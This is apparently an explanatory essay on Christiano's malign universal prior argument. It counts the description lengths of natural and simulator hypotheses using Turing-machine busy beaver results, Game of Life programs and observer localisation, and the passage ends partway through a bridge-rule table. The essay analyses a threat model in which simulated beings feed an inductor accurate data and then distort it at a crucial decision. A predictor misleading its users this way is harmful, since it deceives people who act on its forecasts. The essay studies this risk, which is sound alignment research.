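# The Description Length of Simulator Hypotheses in the Universal Prior

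## How the universal prior charges for a hypothesis

The universal prior assigns probabilities to data before any of it has been observed. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published it in 1964 as a general starting point for prediction, and it is often named after him. It covers every computer program that could have produced a given string of bits and gives shorter programs more weight. An inductor, meaning whoever predicts data with this prior, discards each program whose output doesn't match the bits observed so far and averages the predictions of the remaining programs.

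In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that, for some data, the programs that fit the data and have the most weight may be very odd. They simulate a simple universe other than our own, whose inhabitants deliberately write the data where the program reads it and later distort it. Whether such programs outweigh the ordinary explanation of the data depends on which takes fewer bits of code, and people who have tried to count the bits disagree.

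### Length and weight

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, define the universal probability of a string x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), where the sum runs over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program's length is its number of bits on some fixed universal machine, which is a computer or programming language that can run any program. A program is "minimal" if cutting bits off its end would stop it from printing x. Counting only minimal programs keeps the sum from including the same program many times with different padding. The output only has to begin with x, so a program may go on printing forever.

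The weighting follows from an assumption of ignorance, under which all programs of exactly ℓ bits, for some large ℓ, are equally likely and each has probability 2^(−ℓ). A program that needs only its first n bits runs the same way whatever the other ℓ − n bits are, so it appears 2^(ℓ−n) times among them and has total probability 2^(−n). Rathmanner and Hutter point out that this makes M(x) the probability that the machine outputs x when fed a stream of coin flips. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses the same sum for a machine that streams its output while reading its input.

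The inductor predicts by comparing the probabilities of possible continuations, each of which is a sum over programs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives a simple example in which the inductor has seen 0101. It takes the probabilities of 01010 and 01011 and rescales them to add to one.

Because each of these programs is deterministic, evidence either eliminates it or leaves its weight unchanged. A program that doesn't print the observed bits is eliminated, however short it is. Two programs that both print them have the same ratio of weights after a million observations as before the first. Length therefore only determines the relative weights of programs that fit the data.

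A program that contains the whole string and prints it will always fit the data. For a million bits of data, this program is about a million bits long. It is useless for prediction, because an equally long program prints the same string with the last bit flipped. A theory must be much shorter than the data to predict anything useful.

### Turning bits into odds

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. A ten-bit difference therefore gives odds of 1,024 to one, twenty bits about a million to one, and thirty bits about a billion to one. Probabilities can also be converted to bits. An event with probability f corresponds to log₂(1/f) bits, which is about ten bits for a one-in-a-thousand event and a little under seven for a one-in-a-hundred event. The length of a program and the improbability of the events it relies on can therefore be added together in bits.

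The weights of different programs with the same output add up. If k programs of n bits each all print the data, together they weigh as much as a single program of n − log₂(k) bits. For example, 1,024 programs of 100 bits have the same total weight as one program of 90 bits. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that a hypothesis can therefore be probable because one short code describes it or because many codes do, which may happen when a description leaves open choices, such as a coordinate system, that don't affect the result. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that the shortest program dominates the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2 to the minus its length. That approximation is good enough for general theorems, but a few tens of bits can decide the dispute over simulators, so a thousand programs slightly longer than the shortest one matter there.

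Description lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter. Rathmanner and Hutter treat the remaining arbitrariness as a "philosophical nuisance" that is serious only for contrived machines, and they assume that a short interpreter exists between any two natural ones. Sterkenburg is more cautious, noting that the gap between two machines can be arbitrarily large for a particular string, and that the constant becomes negligible only as the string grows while the machines stay fixed. The bit count for a simulated universe therefore depends on the language, and a twenty-bit advantage in one language may be absent in another.

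The universal prior does not penalise programs for running time. Xu stresses that this produces a strange notion of simplicity. A loop that runs 10^100 times can take less code than one that runs some irregular fifty-digit number of times, since the irregular number needs about 166 bits to write out and the round one hardly any. If the data is what a certain person types, a program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its first moment. Xu thinks simulating the universe probably takes less code than simulating the Earth, because the universe's starting conditions are simpler, although the instructions for picking out the typing will then be long. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), objects that nobody would want this indifference to speed in a method for practical use. Priors that penalise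 slow programs do change the count. Ignoring running time is also one reason no computer can evaluate the universal prior exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything and no general method identifies them all.

Because the universal prior ignores running time, a roundabout program can easily be the shortest. Xu illustrates this with an invented version of Python in which every letter and digit of code must be typed ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs the quoted text that follows it, so the shortest way to write nearly any program in the new language is to type exec, which takes forty characters, and then put ordinary Python in quotes. This shortens a 500-letter program from 5,000 characters to about 550. If the new language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass that feature.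 In Christiano's argument, the simulated universe corresponds to exec.

### A camera in 2020

In Christiano's example, set in 2020, some people build a camera for their AI, collect a sequence of bits from it, and condition the universal prior on that sequence. They use the resulting predictions to make decisions with real economic stakes. The question is which programs print those bits.

The natural hypothesis is a program that runs the true physics of our universe and reads the data at the camera, where it arises. Besides the physics, the program must specify where the camera is, picking out the Earth among all the planets and this sensor among everything on Earth. It must also describe how the camera works and moves in enough detail to convert the states of matter inside it into bits. Christiano put the program's total length far below that of existing compression algorithms, but long enough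 that a rival hypothesis could be shorter.

His rival hypothesis, the simulator hypothesis, is a program that runs another, simpler universe for a very long time and reads its output from one spot there, the output channel. Life appears and spreads in that universe, works out the physics of that universe, and reasons about which spots a short program would be likely to read. The inhabitants (the simulators, from here on) choose one such spot and write there the bits that the camera in our universe records. They want to influence a universe they cannot otherwise reach, through an inductor who acts on the predictions. So they write accurate data for as long as it takes to keep their program among the surviving programs, then distort the data when an important decision depends on the predictions.

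Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns misleading needs no extra code for the switch. The code specifies a universe and a place to read from it. The inhabitants of that universe come up with the plan to be accurate first and distort later, and they do so while the program runs, which adds nothing to its length.

The well-known guarantees for this kind of prediction don't rule the scenario out either. Sterkenburg briefly proves that a weighted mixture of predictors never does much worse than any one of its members. If the member started with weight w, the mixture's total extra loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits, where the loss on each observation is the logarithm of one over the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. If the natural hypothesis is n bits long and correct, the inductor can lose at most n bits over the entire future. But the bound limits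 only the total loss, not when it occurs. Ten of those bits could fall on a single decision, where the inductor would give the true outcome a probability of about one in a thousand. The inductor rules out the misleading program as soon as the program's false bit fails to match the camera, but that may be too late to help.

### The count

The natural hypothesis has three costs. The simulator hypothesis has three of the same kind and two more.

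| Cost in bits | Natural hypothesis | Simulator hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Laws and starting conditions of the true universe | Laws and starting conditions of the other universe |
| Pointer | Where and when the camera records | Where and when to read the output channel |
| Decoding rule | From the camera's physical states to bits | From the channel's physical states to bits |
| Action | None | Improbability that the inhabitants try to drive this channel |
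| Target string | None | Improbability that they send this data and not some other |

Pointer and decoding rule together make up the bridge rule, the link between a physical world and an observer's data.

The improbabilities in the last two rows apply to a family of programs, since a single deterministic program either prints the camera's bits or doesn't. Consider all the programs that run some simple universe with inhabitants and read some simple channel in it. In many of them nobody ever touches the channel, so the program prints whatever nature leaves there, which will not match a camera on Earth. Suppose that in a thousandth of the family, measured by weight, the inhabitants do try to control the channel that their program reads. Only that thousandth can still contribute to the probability of our string, and since weights add, the effect is the same as about ten extra bits of code. The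 choice of target works the same way. Simulators who write for an inductor in some other universe, or for a different camera in this one, contribute nothing to the probability of our string, so the share who pick our string determines the fifth term. The natural hypothesis needs neither term, because a camera records what is in front of it and the string follows once the physics, pointer and decoding rule are specified.

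If the natural hypothesis takes N bits in total and the simulator hypothesis takes S, the odds in favour of the simulators are 2^(N − S) to one, so only the difference matters. With made-up totals of 600 for N and 590 for S, the simulators are ahead by about a thousand to one and hold 99.9% of the weight that the two hypotheses share. Totals of 60,000 and 59,990 give the same odds. Adding twenty bits to S in either case makes the odds about a thousand to one against the simulators. As Xu notes, a universe with intelligent life need be simple only relative to the other programs that predict equally well. The natural hypothesis contains a universe too, so it proves little that such a universe sounds like an extravagant thing to put in a computer program.

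Any description length that both hypotheses need cancels when they are compared. Camera noise is an example. Where the true physics leaves a bit of the recording to chance, the natural program has to include that bit in its code. The simulators can't predict the bit either. At best they can write it with the right probabilities, and the chance of matching the recording then adds, on average, the same number of bits to the simulator hypothesis. Noise therefore doesn't change the average difference in length between the two hypotheses, however long and noisy the recording is.

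*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) quotes Wei Dai's comparison for a variant in which the two universes have the same laws and the simulators build physical replicas of our world, with hidden devices for interfering at crucial moments. In Dai's version, each total is the sum of the complexities of the laws, the starting conditions given the laws, and a pointer. The laws cancel out, leaving two sets of starting conditions and two pointers to compare. Dai expects these to be nearly equal in complexity, provided that the simulators' civilisation and its machinery arise from the physics and need no description of their own.

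Wyeth, who had earlier rejected Christiano's argument, cancels different terms. He lets the other universe have its own laws and observes that simulators would care only about worlds with decision-makers in them. That interest supplies much of the information that the natural hypothesis needs a long pointer to specify, because the prior itself does not favor our data over data from inside a star or a cloud of dust. This leaves him comparing the bits needed for the physics of the simulators' universe with those needed for a pointer to our planet and our inductor. He could not tell which takes more bits, though he doubted that the pointer could take many more than the physics.

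## The cost of a universe that produces its own inhabitants

Wyeth's comparison requires a figure for the length of a program that runs the physics of the simulators' universe. This program need not be long, even though that universe contains a civilisation able to work out the universe's laws and predict a camera in ours, because a program's length counts only its code, not everything that appears while it runs. For example, writing out one human genome letter by letter takes about six billion bits, but a program that runs the physics of our universe from the beginning produces vast numbers of genomes without any of them being written in its code.

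The simulator hypothesis saves code in the same way. Its program contains laws and a starting state, and life may develop as the program runs. Christiano thinks life will quite likely appear somewhere in a huge, simple, lawful universe that runs for a very long time, and gradually spread until it controls most of it. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu adds that evolution is a relatively simple mathematical regularity, so it should occur under many different laws.

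Life can also be extremely rare without making the program much longer. The universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so a short program can run a universe so large that an event with a one in 10^50 chance per planet happens many times. The laws must still permit life, and the starting state must lead to it.

### From states to bits

Christiano guessed in 2016 that Turing machines with only two to four states can probably implement rich physical universes hospitable to life. A Turing machine is a minimal computer with a head that moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. The machine is always in one of a few internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

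Some years later he illustrated the argument with a story in which our civilisation discovers that its entire physics may fit a Turing machine with 22 states. He didn't offer this as an estimate, and said that a Turing machine probably isn't the simplest way to write our physics.

To compare these numbers with the rest of the count, we need to convert states into bits. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the number of possible tables. A machine with n states and m symbols has nm table entries. Each entry either halts the machine or combines one of m symbols, one of two directions and one of n states, so it has 2nm + 1 options. This gives (2nm + 1)^(nm) possible tables, and specifying one takes nm × log₂(2nm + 1) bits.

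A four-state, two-symbol machine is one of 17^8 tables, or about seven billion, so it takes 33 bits to specify. Two states take 13 bits, five take 44, and 22 take 285. These figures are too high because the names of the states are arbitrary. One can relabel the states of a 22-state machine, except the starting state, in 21! ways without changing what the machine does. The weights of all those tables add up, which reduces the 285 bits by about 65. For four states the reduction is less than three bits.

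A much larger reduction may be possible because the simulators don't have to live in any particular universe. Specifying one particular 22-state table takes 285 bits. Suppose that one such table in a million runs a universe with intelligent life. Those tables together have a millionth of the weight of all 22-state tables, so specifying some civilisation or other takes about 20 bits, plus a few for the number 22. The natural hypothesis gets no such reduction, because the camera's data depends on the physics of our own universe. For the simulators, the smallest machine that supports life sets only an upper limit on the number of bits needed, and the actual number depends on how common life is among short programs. Nobody knows how common it is, but people have now examined nearly all of the very shortest machines.

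### What the busy beaver results rule out

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver problem. One version is to find the largest number of steps an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can run before halting when it starts on a blank tape. Solving it requires working out which machines halt and which run forever, so every solution also provides a survey of how small machines behave.

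The longest halting run for a five-state machine is 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard and colleagues, an online collaboration mostly of people without academic posts, proved this in Coq, a program that checks proofs. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables, but many differ only in the names of their states or in entries that the machine never uses. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789 machines, and the collaboration had to determine whether each one halts. It also proved that the longest halting run for two states and four symbols is 3,932,964 steps, and confirmed an older result of 107 steps for four states and two symbols.

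These results rule out life in every halting machine of these sizes. A five-state machine that halts visits at most 12,289 tape cells, far too few to hold a civilisation.

The evidence on machines that run forever is more a catalogue of observed behaviours than a theorem. The collaboration estimates that about 80% of the five-state machines it enumerated end up repeating a single pattern while drifting along the tape. Others sweep back and forth across a growing stretch of regular pattern, draw fractals, or count up in base 2, 3 or 3/2 or in sums of Fibonacci numbers. Only 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10^51 steps and then repeats a cycle of about 8.5 billion steps forever.

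Nothing in the catalogue looks like a world in which anything could evolve, so Christiano's range of two to four states is almost certainly too low for machines with two symbols and a blank tape. This falls short of a proof, partly because a machine that never halts could still do something complicated on its tape.

The collaboration also discarded machines with no halting entry, since they obviously never halt. If such a machine leaves at least one of its ten entries unused, it behaves like some machine in the survey, but a machine that uses all ten has no counterpart there. This gap matters because a program meant to run a universe forever doesn't need a halting entry.

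A newer result narrows the gap for four-state machines. The "beeping" busy beaver problem is to find the latest step at which a machine with a given number of states can enter a chosen state for the last time, which makes sense even for machines that never halt. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reports that a contributor using Anthropic's Claude proved the four-state answer in August 2026. The answer is step 32,779,478, so a four-state machine will keep returning forever to any state it enters after that step. The result doesn't describe what is on the tape.

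### One more state or symbol

Christiano didn't say how many symbols his machines have, and the conclusion depends on that number. BusyBeaverWiki, the collaboration's reference site, keeps a count of the machines for which it is still unknown whether they halt when started on a blank tape. At the end of October 2026, the count was as follows.

| States | Symbols | Bits to pick out one table | Undecided machines |
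|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 33 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 38 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 44 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 44 | 37 |
| 6 | 2 | 56 | 608 |
| 4 | 3 | 56 | about 4.7 million |
| 3 | 4 | 56 | about 11.4 million |
| 7 | 2 | 68 | about 15.7 million |

Machines with four states and three symbols are within Christiano's range, and millions of them remain undecided. If the smallest machine that supports life is one of these, the upper limit on the simulators' description length rises from 33 bits to 56. The extra 23 bits correspond to a factor of about eight million in weight. That difference would matter if the competing hypotheses had similar weights, but it is small compared with the hundreds of bits that our own physics may need.

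Of the roughly 33 billion machines in the enumeration with six states and two symbols, 1,303 remain undecided, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* page. The table lists 608 because it groups machines with equivalent behaviour. The best known is Antihydra, which in effect starts with the number 8, repeatedly multiplies by 3/2 and rounds down, and tallies the odd and even results. It halts only if the odd results at some point number more than twice the even ones. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this extremely close to zero, but nobody has proved that it never happens. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a similar rule. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(3,3)* page describes the same kind of obstacle for a machine with three states and three symbols, and its *BB(2,5)* page does so for one with two states and five symbols.

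A machine can be hard to predict without offering any obvious way for life to evolve in it. Antihydra, for example, only does arithmetic on one growing number. Still, these machines show that simple tables become hard to understand very quickly as states are added. In June 2025, a contributor found a six-state machine that runs for an enormous number of steps before halting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson then suggested, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, that the standard axioms of mathematics might already fail to determine the busy beaver value at seven, eight or nine states. He had previously conjectured that this happens by 20 states.

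Deliberately designed machines give some sense of what a few hundred bits can do. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By the same formula, it takes about 333 bits to describe. A 15-state machine that does the same for a conjecture of Paul Erdős takes about 178. A 22-state physics would thus be somewhat shorter than the Goldbach machine. That is very short for a whole physics, but the Game of Life makes it less absurd than it sounds.

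### Starting from something other than a blank tape

John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every tick, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and every other cell dies or stays dead. An empty grid stays empty forever, but with a suitable starting pattern the Game of Life can carry out any computation. A survey of universes that tried only blank starting states would therefore rank it among the least interesting.

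The same may be true of some small Turing machines. Blanchard and colleagues list as an open question whether any machine with five states and two symbols is universal. They see this as a reason to study five-state machines on tapes that aren't blank.

Blank tapes are also unrepresentative of the coin flips behind the universal prior. A program might use the first million flips as the starting state of its universe. Specifying any one start takes a million bits, but the simulators don't need a particular one. If half of all starts lead to intelligent life, the whole family of such starts adds only one bit to the description of the laws, and if one in a thousand does, it adds about ten. A random start therefore adds few bits as long as life is a fairly typical result, but the busy beaver results don't show whether it is.

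However, a machine that reads random input needs a larger table for the same number of states. Consider a machine with an input tape and two work tapes, all using two symbols. It reads three symbols at once, so it needs eight entries per state instead of two, or 32 entries for four states. Each entry has to give the next state, a symbol and a direction for both work tapes, and whether to move the input tape forward. That takes seven bits per entry, or 224 bits in total, even before the machine has any instructions for producing output. A four-state machine can therefore take 33 bits or well over 200 to specify. As before, this counts the bits needed to specify one particular table, and the simulators could need far fewer if many tables support life.

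### The Game of Life as a price list

Xu estimates the description length of a specific universe, the Game of Life, instead of counting states. He looks for short implementations of its rules in code golf, where programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. The solutions he found take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes (48, 256, 312 or 768 bits), depending on the language. A friend of his, who wrote the 96-byte version, thinks the six-byte one contains only about four bytes of information.

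Xu thinks a starting pattern inside an 8 by 8 box would be enough to produce intelligent life. Each of the 64 cells is live or dead, so the pattern takes 64 bits, which is half of the 16 bytes he estimates for the whole simulator hypothesis. It is also the least supported figure in the estimate, and Xu says he isn't an expert. For comparison, he notes that the smallest pattern in the Game of Life that grows forever has ten cells, and that a pattern of 12 cells copies itself in HighLife, a variant with one extra rule for when a dead cell becomes live.

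Neither is close to life. Endless growth can be completely repetitive, and the ten-cell pattern eventually becomes a moving object that leaves a trail of identical blocks. The HighLife pattern does reproduce, but evolution also needs copies that differ slightly, pass on their differences and survive collisions with their surroundings. In the Game of Life itself, hobbyists have built patterns that copy themselves, so its rules do allow reproduction. But people had to design these patterns carefully, and they are far from a 64-cell pattern that develops into a civilisation by itself. Andrew Wade's Gemini, a 2010 pattern that builds a copy of itself and dismantles the original, is more than four million cells wide.

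A program doesn't have to list its starting cells one by one, though. A short piece of code can fill a vast area with the binary digits of the square root of 2, which look random in every test anyone has tried. If they really do behave like random digits, a large enough area contains every pattern of Gemini's size many times over. Specifying the starting state then takes only enough bits to write "the digits of √2" and a large number. In most languages this is more than 64 bits but far fewer than it would take to list Gemini's cells. It is harder to tell whether anything in such a universe would survive among the debris and go on to evolve. If so, Xu's 64 bits are roughly right; otherwise, no starting state of this kind will work, and the simulators need different laws.

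### What a rich language hides

The gap between the shortest and longest programs for the Game of Life is 720 bits, or 736 if the six-byte one contains only four bytes of information. That is far more than any difference so far between two-state, five-state and 22-state machines. Every version has the same laws, so the whole gap comes from the languages.

We can estimate how much the shortest version relies on its language. The rule has to give an outcome for live and dead cells with zero to eight live neighbours. As a table, that is 18 yes-or-no entries, or 18 bits. If the program contains 32 bits of information, only about 14 are left for setting up a grid, counting neighbours and repeating the update forever, so the language must already have short commands for most of this. The universal prior leaves out the information needed to build those commands into the language, because it counts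 only the program and not the machine that runs it.

*Lambda Calculus Prior* makes the related point that translating between formalisms may introduce large differences in description length. The lambda calculus, in which every program is built from functions, provides a second test of very short programs, with sizes that are already in bits. By August 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed the busy beaver problem for the lambda calculus as solved for every size up to 41 bits. As with Turing machines, this settles which of these programs finish, but one that never finishes could in principle be running something interesting.

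Xu uses the smallest of his four figures for the Game of Life, arguing that simulators can concentrate on inductors whose universal machine gives their universe a short description. That is a reasonable way for simulators to choose whom to influence, but measuring how exposed a particular inductor is requires keeping its language fixed and finding the universe with life that has the shortest description in that language. If the language needs 768 bits for the Game of Life, a different universe with life may have a shorter description. Christiano calls the Game of Life an extremely unnatural physics for a prior based on Turing machines.

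This makes the choice of language a weak defence. A language without convenient commands for grids gives the Game of Life a long description, but it may give some other universe a short one, and the simulators could live in any of these universes. To remove their advantage, a language would have to make the description of every universe with life at least about as long as ours. Nobody knows how to design such a language without already knowing the true physics.

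### The length of our own physics

No one can yet measure the other side of the comparison, the length of the true physics, because physicists have no complete theory. The current theory of particles contains about two dozen constants that have to be measured. Ten decimal digits take 33 bits, so giving each constant to ten digits would take about 800 bits in total, not counting the equations or the starting state of the universe. A deeper theory might derive all the constants from something much shorter, and in Christiano's story everything fits into 285 bits. But predicting a camera might require more than ten digits of some constants.

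If universes as small as the ones in Christiano's guess or Xu's example can support life, the simulators' physics probably takes hundreds fewer bits to describe than ours. If they can't, the saving is smaller, but the simulators' physics still need not take more bits than ours. Our universe's laws have produced a civilisation, so simulators could live under the same laws, as in Wei Dai's variant. The bits needed to specify the laws then cancel, and if the starting state is also the same, the whole physics term cancels.

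The simulators' physics therefore need not take more bits to describe than ours, provided that a universe like ours has enough room and energy for its inhabitants to calculate what the camera will record. Suppose the true physics takes 800 bits. If the universe with the shortest description that produces suitable inhabitants takes 250, the simulators' physics is 550 bits shorter. If that universe is ours, the two lengths are equal. Evidence against tiny universes, such as the busy beaver results, can shrink the difference but can't make the simulators' physics longer than ours.

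## The cost of saying where, when and how to read

A program that runs the physics of a universe also needs a bridge rule before it can predict anything. A universe contains many things that could supply a string of bits, and the bridge rule picks one of them and reads it.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives an extreme case in which the instructions for where, when and how to read the output make up nearly the whole program. Writing the counting numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) produces a single endless string. A tiny program can do this in place of the laws of nature, and its output contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. But the record is useless to anyone who doesn't know where it starts. Read as a binary number, the record is its own place in the count, so giving its position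 takes about as many bits as writing it out, and the short program saves nothing.

Hutter therefore scores a theory by the combined length of two programs, one that generates a universe and one that extracts a particular observer's data from it. The second program must contain all the information about the observer's location, orientation and ability to perceive. Hutter calls this part observer localisation. His standard observer is a video camera whose recording grows bit by bit, much like the camera in Christiano's example. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) presents the rule as a remedy for a problem with multiverse theories, which contain so many universes that they predict nothing until someone specifies where the observer is.

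Shortening one of the two programs can lengthen the other. Hutter's example is the astronomical tables available in 1600. A theory with the Sun at the centre has simpler laws than one with the Earth at the centre, but the tables list the planets' positions as seen from Earth, so the extraction program needs a coordinate conversion. If both theories fitted the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if its simpler laws saved more bits than the conversion added.

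### Where to read

Some places can take far more bits to specify than others. Suppose a universe is a flat grid with 2^100 cells on each side, starts with a single filled cell and runs for 2^100 ticks. The number of bits in an explicit address is log₂ of the number of places, so an arbitrary cell takes 100 bits for its column and 100 for its row. A cleverer notation can't shorten the address much for most cells, because there are fewer than 2^100 bit strings shorter than 100 bits. Even the best notation could give addresses that short to fewer than one cell in 10^30.

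The starting cell is one of the few cells that can be located with a short description. The program has to fill that cell, so its code already contains the position, and the pointer can reuse it. If this takes five bits, a program that reads the starting cell is 195 bits shorter than one that reads an arbitrary cell, and has about 5 × 10^58 times the weight. We can call such a place a landmark. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests the cells that are alive at the start as the same kind of landmark for the Game of Life.

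Cells near a landmark also take few bits to specify. A cell within a thousand columns and a thousand rows of the starting cell takes about 22 bits on top of the five. The number of bits has to rise with distance, as Christiano points out. The shares of programs that read from different regions can't add up to more than one, so in an endless space the share for a single region must shrink towards zero as the regions get farther away.

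A larger target also takes fewer bits to locate. If the pointer can land anywhere in a block 2^20 cells on a side, it needs 80 bits for each coordinate instead of 100. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* applies this idea to observers, so that an observer's weight depends on the weight of their universe and on the fraction of its resources that they involve. According to the post, a relatively short program can run the universe, and another relatively short one can locate the observer in it. Its author also guesses that no other program so short could produce a pattern as complex as an observer's experience, but Christiano's argument casts doubt on this.

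A program can also find a place by searching for it. Christiano's examples include the highest-energy events in the universe and the sequence that appears most often. The program computes a score for every spot and reads at the one with the best score. That takes an enormous amount of computation, but the universal prior penalizes only the program's length, which is nearly the same whatever the size of the grid. In the invented universe, a search rule of 60 bits would therefore be 140 bits shorter than an explicit address. In a universe of only a million cells, where an address takes 20 bits, the same rule would be 40 bits longer than the address.

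In a universe that never ends, a program that uses a search rule also needs a time limit, because the highest-energy event might always be still to come. Any large round number will do. A more serious restriction is that the score must have a short definition in terms of the variables the program already uses. Energy probably has one in a universe like ours, but "looks like a camera" doesn't.

The natural hypothesis could still use a search. Christiano considers a program that tries short ways of extracting bits, one after another, until it finds one with a certain property, such as output that resembles video. But a universe with one civilisation like ours contains a great many streams that resemble video. If there are a billion, the program still needs 30 bits to choose the right one, in addition to the code that recognises video.

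### When to start

Specifying an arbitrary tick in the invented universe takes 100 bits, which makes 300 in total with an arbitrary cell. A round number, such as a power of two, takes far fewer. Only 100 powers of two are below 2^100, so choosing one takes seven bits, plus a few for the instruction to raise two to a power. Xu suggests busy beaver numbers, which a program can generate by running a small machine until it halts. The longest-running six-state machine yet found takes 56 bits to specify, and its halting time is too large to write out in digits.

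Simulators need a program that starts reading late, because one that reads from tick zero prints a long stretch of output before any life exists to influence it. Xu's post raises this as an objection and gives Christiano's answer that the natural hypothesis has a similar problem, because a program that predicts what someone will type also has to start reading at a particular time.

However, the simulators' start time takes fewer bits to specify than the camera's. Simulators can use any round number that is late enough, provided they can guess which one the program uses. The camera's first bit arrived at a time that depended on events on Earth, and we have no reason to expect that time to be a round number in the natural units of physics.

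The program also needs an interval between readings. Xu's whole bridge rule for the Game of Life is "read <cell> every <large number> time ticks", and he doubts that it takes more than two bytes, or 16 bits. He assumes that the cell takes almost no information to specify and that any convenient large number will serve as the interval. Under those assumptions, the figure is believable if the language has short commands for reading a cell and for writing a large number. For an arbitrary cell in a grid as large as the invented one, it would be too low by about 200 bits.

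Instead of a start time, the program can contain a trigger pattern and begin printing when that pattern appears at one chosen location. Whoever writes the pattern there decides when the output starts, so a civilisation could take as long as it liked to prepare. The number of bits the pattern needs depends on what the location contains beforehand. If its contents look random, an arbitrary pattern of k bits appears by accident about once in every 2^k readings. Avoiding a false start over 2^100 ticks then requires a pattern of about 100 bits, which adds as much to the program's length as the start time would.

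A long pattern with a short description avoids this. For example, the first thousand binary digits of √2 take perhaps a few dozen bits to describe, and random contents match them at any given moment with probability 2^-1000. A single filled cell is enough to act as a trigger if the spot would otherwise stay empty forever.

Triggers can also shorten the natural hypothesis, because many file formats begin with a fixed signature. Every PNG image, for example, starts with the same eight bytes. But a program that contains only physics would have to spell out most of those 64 bits, so a trigger would save little over an explicit start time.

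### How to turn matter into bits

In the Game of Life, the simplest decoding rule prints 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. Xu notes that reversing the two takes slightly more code. He also mentions rules that check whether a region contains a particular pattern, or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. These rules all work directly with cells the program already simulates.

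A decoding rule takes more bits to specify when it depends on human concepts. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We can describe this in one English sentence because English already has words for the Moon, iron, metres and years. A program that contains only the laws of physics has to define each of these in terms of fields and particles. Xu calls this program very complicated and expects it to have little weight.

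Christiano's example is a hard drive, which stores each bit in the magnetisation of a patch a few tens of nanometres across. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so the drive travels the width of a patch in about a trillionth of a second. The program therefore has to follow the drive rather than read from a fixed location in space. It then has to average the magnetisation over a very large number of atoms, undo the manufacturer's error-correcting code, and reassemble a file whose blocks may be scattered across the disk. If the inductor received the video in a different format from the one on the disk, the program also has to convert the file to that format.

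Christiano describes a Turing machine that simulates the Game of Life and has one state, number 23, for updating a cell with three live neighbours. A rule that prints a 0 whenever the machine enters state 23 adds almost nothing to the machine's description. In his view, reading the hard drive would add a great deal.

However, the hard drive may be an unfairly difficult case, because the natural hypothesis can read the data at any point on its way to the inductor. The shortest program reads it wherever that takes the least code. Somewhere along the way, the bits may pass through a wire one at a time as high and low voltages. Engineers design such wires so that a simple circuit can tell the two levels apart despite noise, which also keeps the decoding rule short. The rule must specify the size of the spot to average over, a threshold between the two levels, and which level counts as 1. Allowing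 five bits, eight bits and one bit for these gives 14 bits.

The code that uses those numbers will be longer. It has to compute something like a voltage from the fundamental fields and keep the location it reads inside the wire as the Earth turns. Many real cables also send data in packets, so the code has to remove the packets' labels and checks, which aren't part of the inductor's string.

A decoding rule doesn't have to be perfect. Hutter lets a theory include a table of corrections for the bits it gets wrong, and adds the length of the table to the total. In a recording of a million bits, each correction takes about 20 bits, because it has to identify one position in a million. A crude rule that makes three mistakes adds 60 bits of corrections to its code, but the total is still shorter if the exact rule needs 100 extra bits of code. If the crude rule keeps making mistakes, the table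 grows with the recording, and the exact rule eventually gives the shorter total.

### What a camera costs

Christiano counts the camera's address separately from the code for reading the camera. He notes that even if the sensor were a perfectly natural object in physics, the program would still have to pick it out from many others. Hutter has estimated the length of most of the address.

Hutter starts by listing all stars in order of their creation. The visible universe has about 10^11 galaxies with about 10^11 stars each, and he triples the product to allow for stars that have already died. Picking the Sun from the list takes log₂(3 × 10^22), or about 75 bits. Picking the Earth from eight planets adds three bits, and picking one person from seven billion adds 33. That makes 111 bits for a human observer. Hutter mentions that plain coordinates in space and time would also work, and would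 take more bits but still very few.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how many bits it takes to specify where, when and how to read a camera's data. Suppose the wire carrying the data is a tenth of a millimetre thick and transmits a million bits a second, and the recording lasts a day.

| Part of the bridge rule | Kind | Bits | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun among the stars | Address | 75 | Size of the universe; code that recognises a star |
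| The Earth among the planets | Address | 3 | Code that recognises a planet |
| The camera, to the nearest centimetre | Address | 82 | Code for coordinates on a rotating planet |
| The wire inside it, to a tenth of a millimetre | Address | 20 | Thickness of the wire |
| The first bit, to a millionth of a second | Address | 79 | Whether a trigger can replace it |
| The interval between bits | Address | 37 | Length of the recording; drift in the camera's clock |
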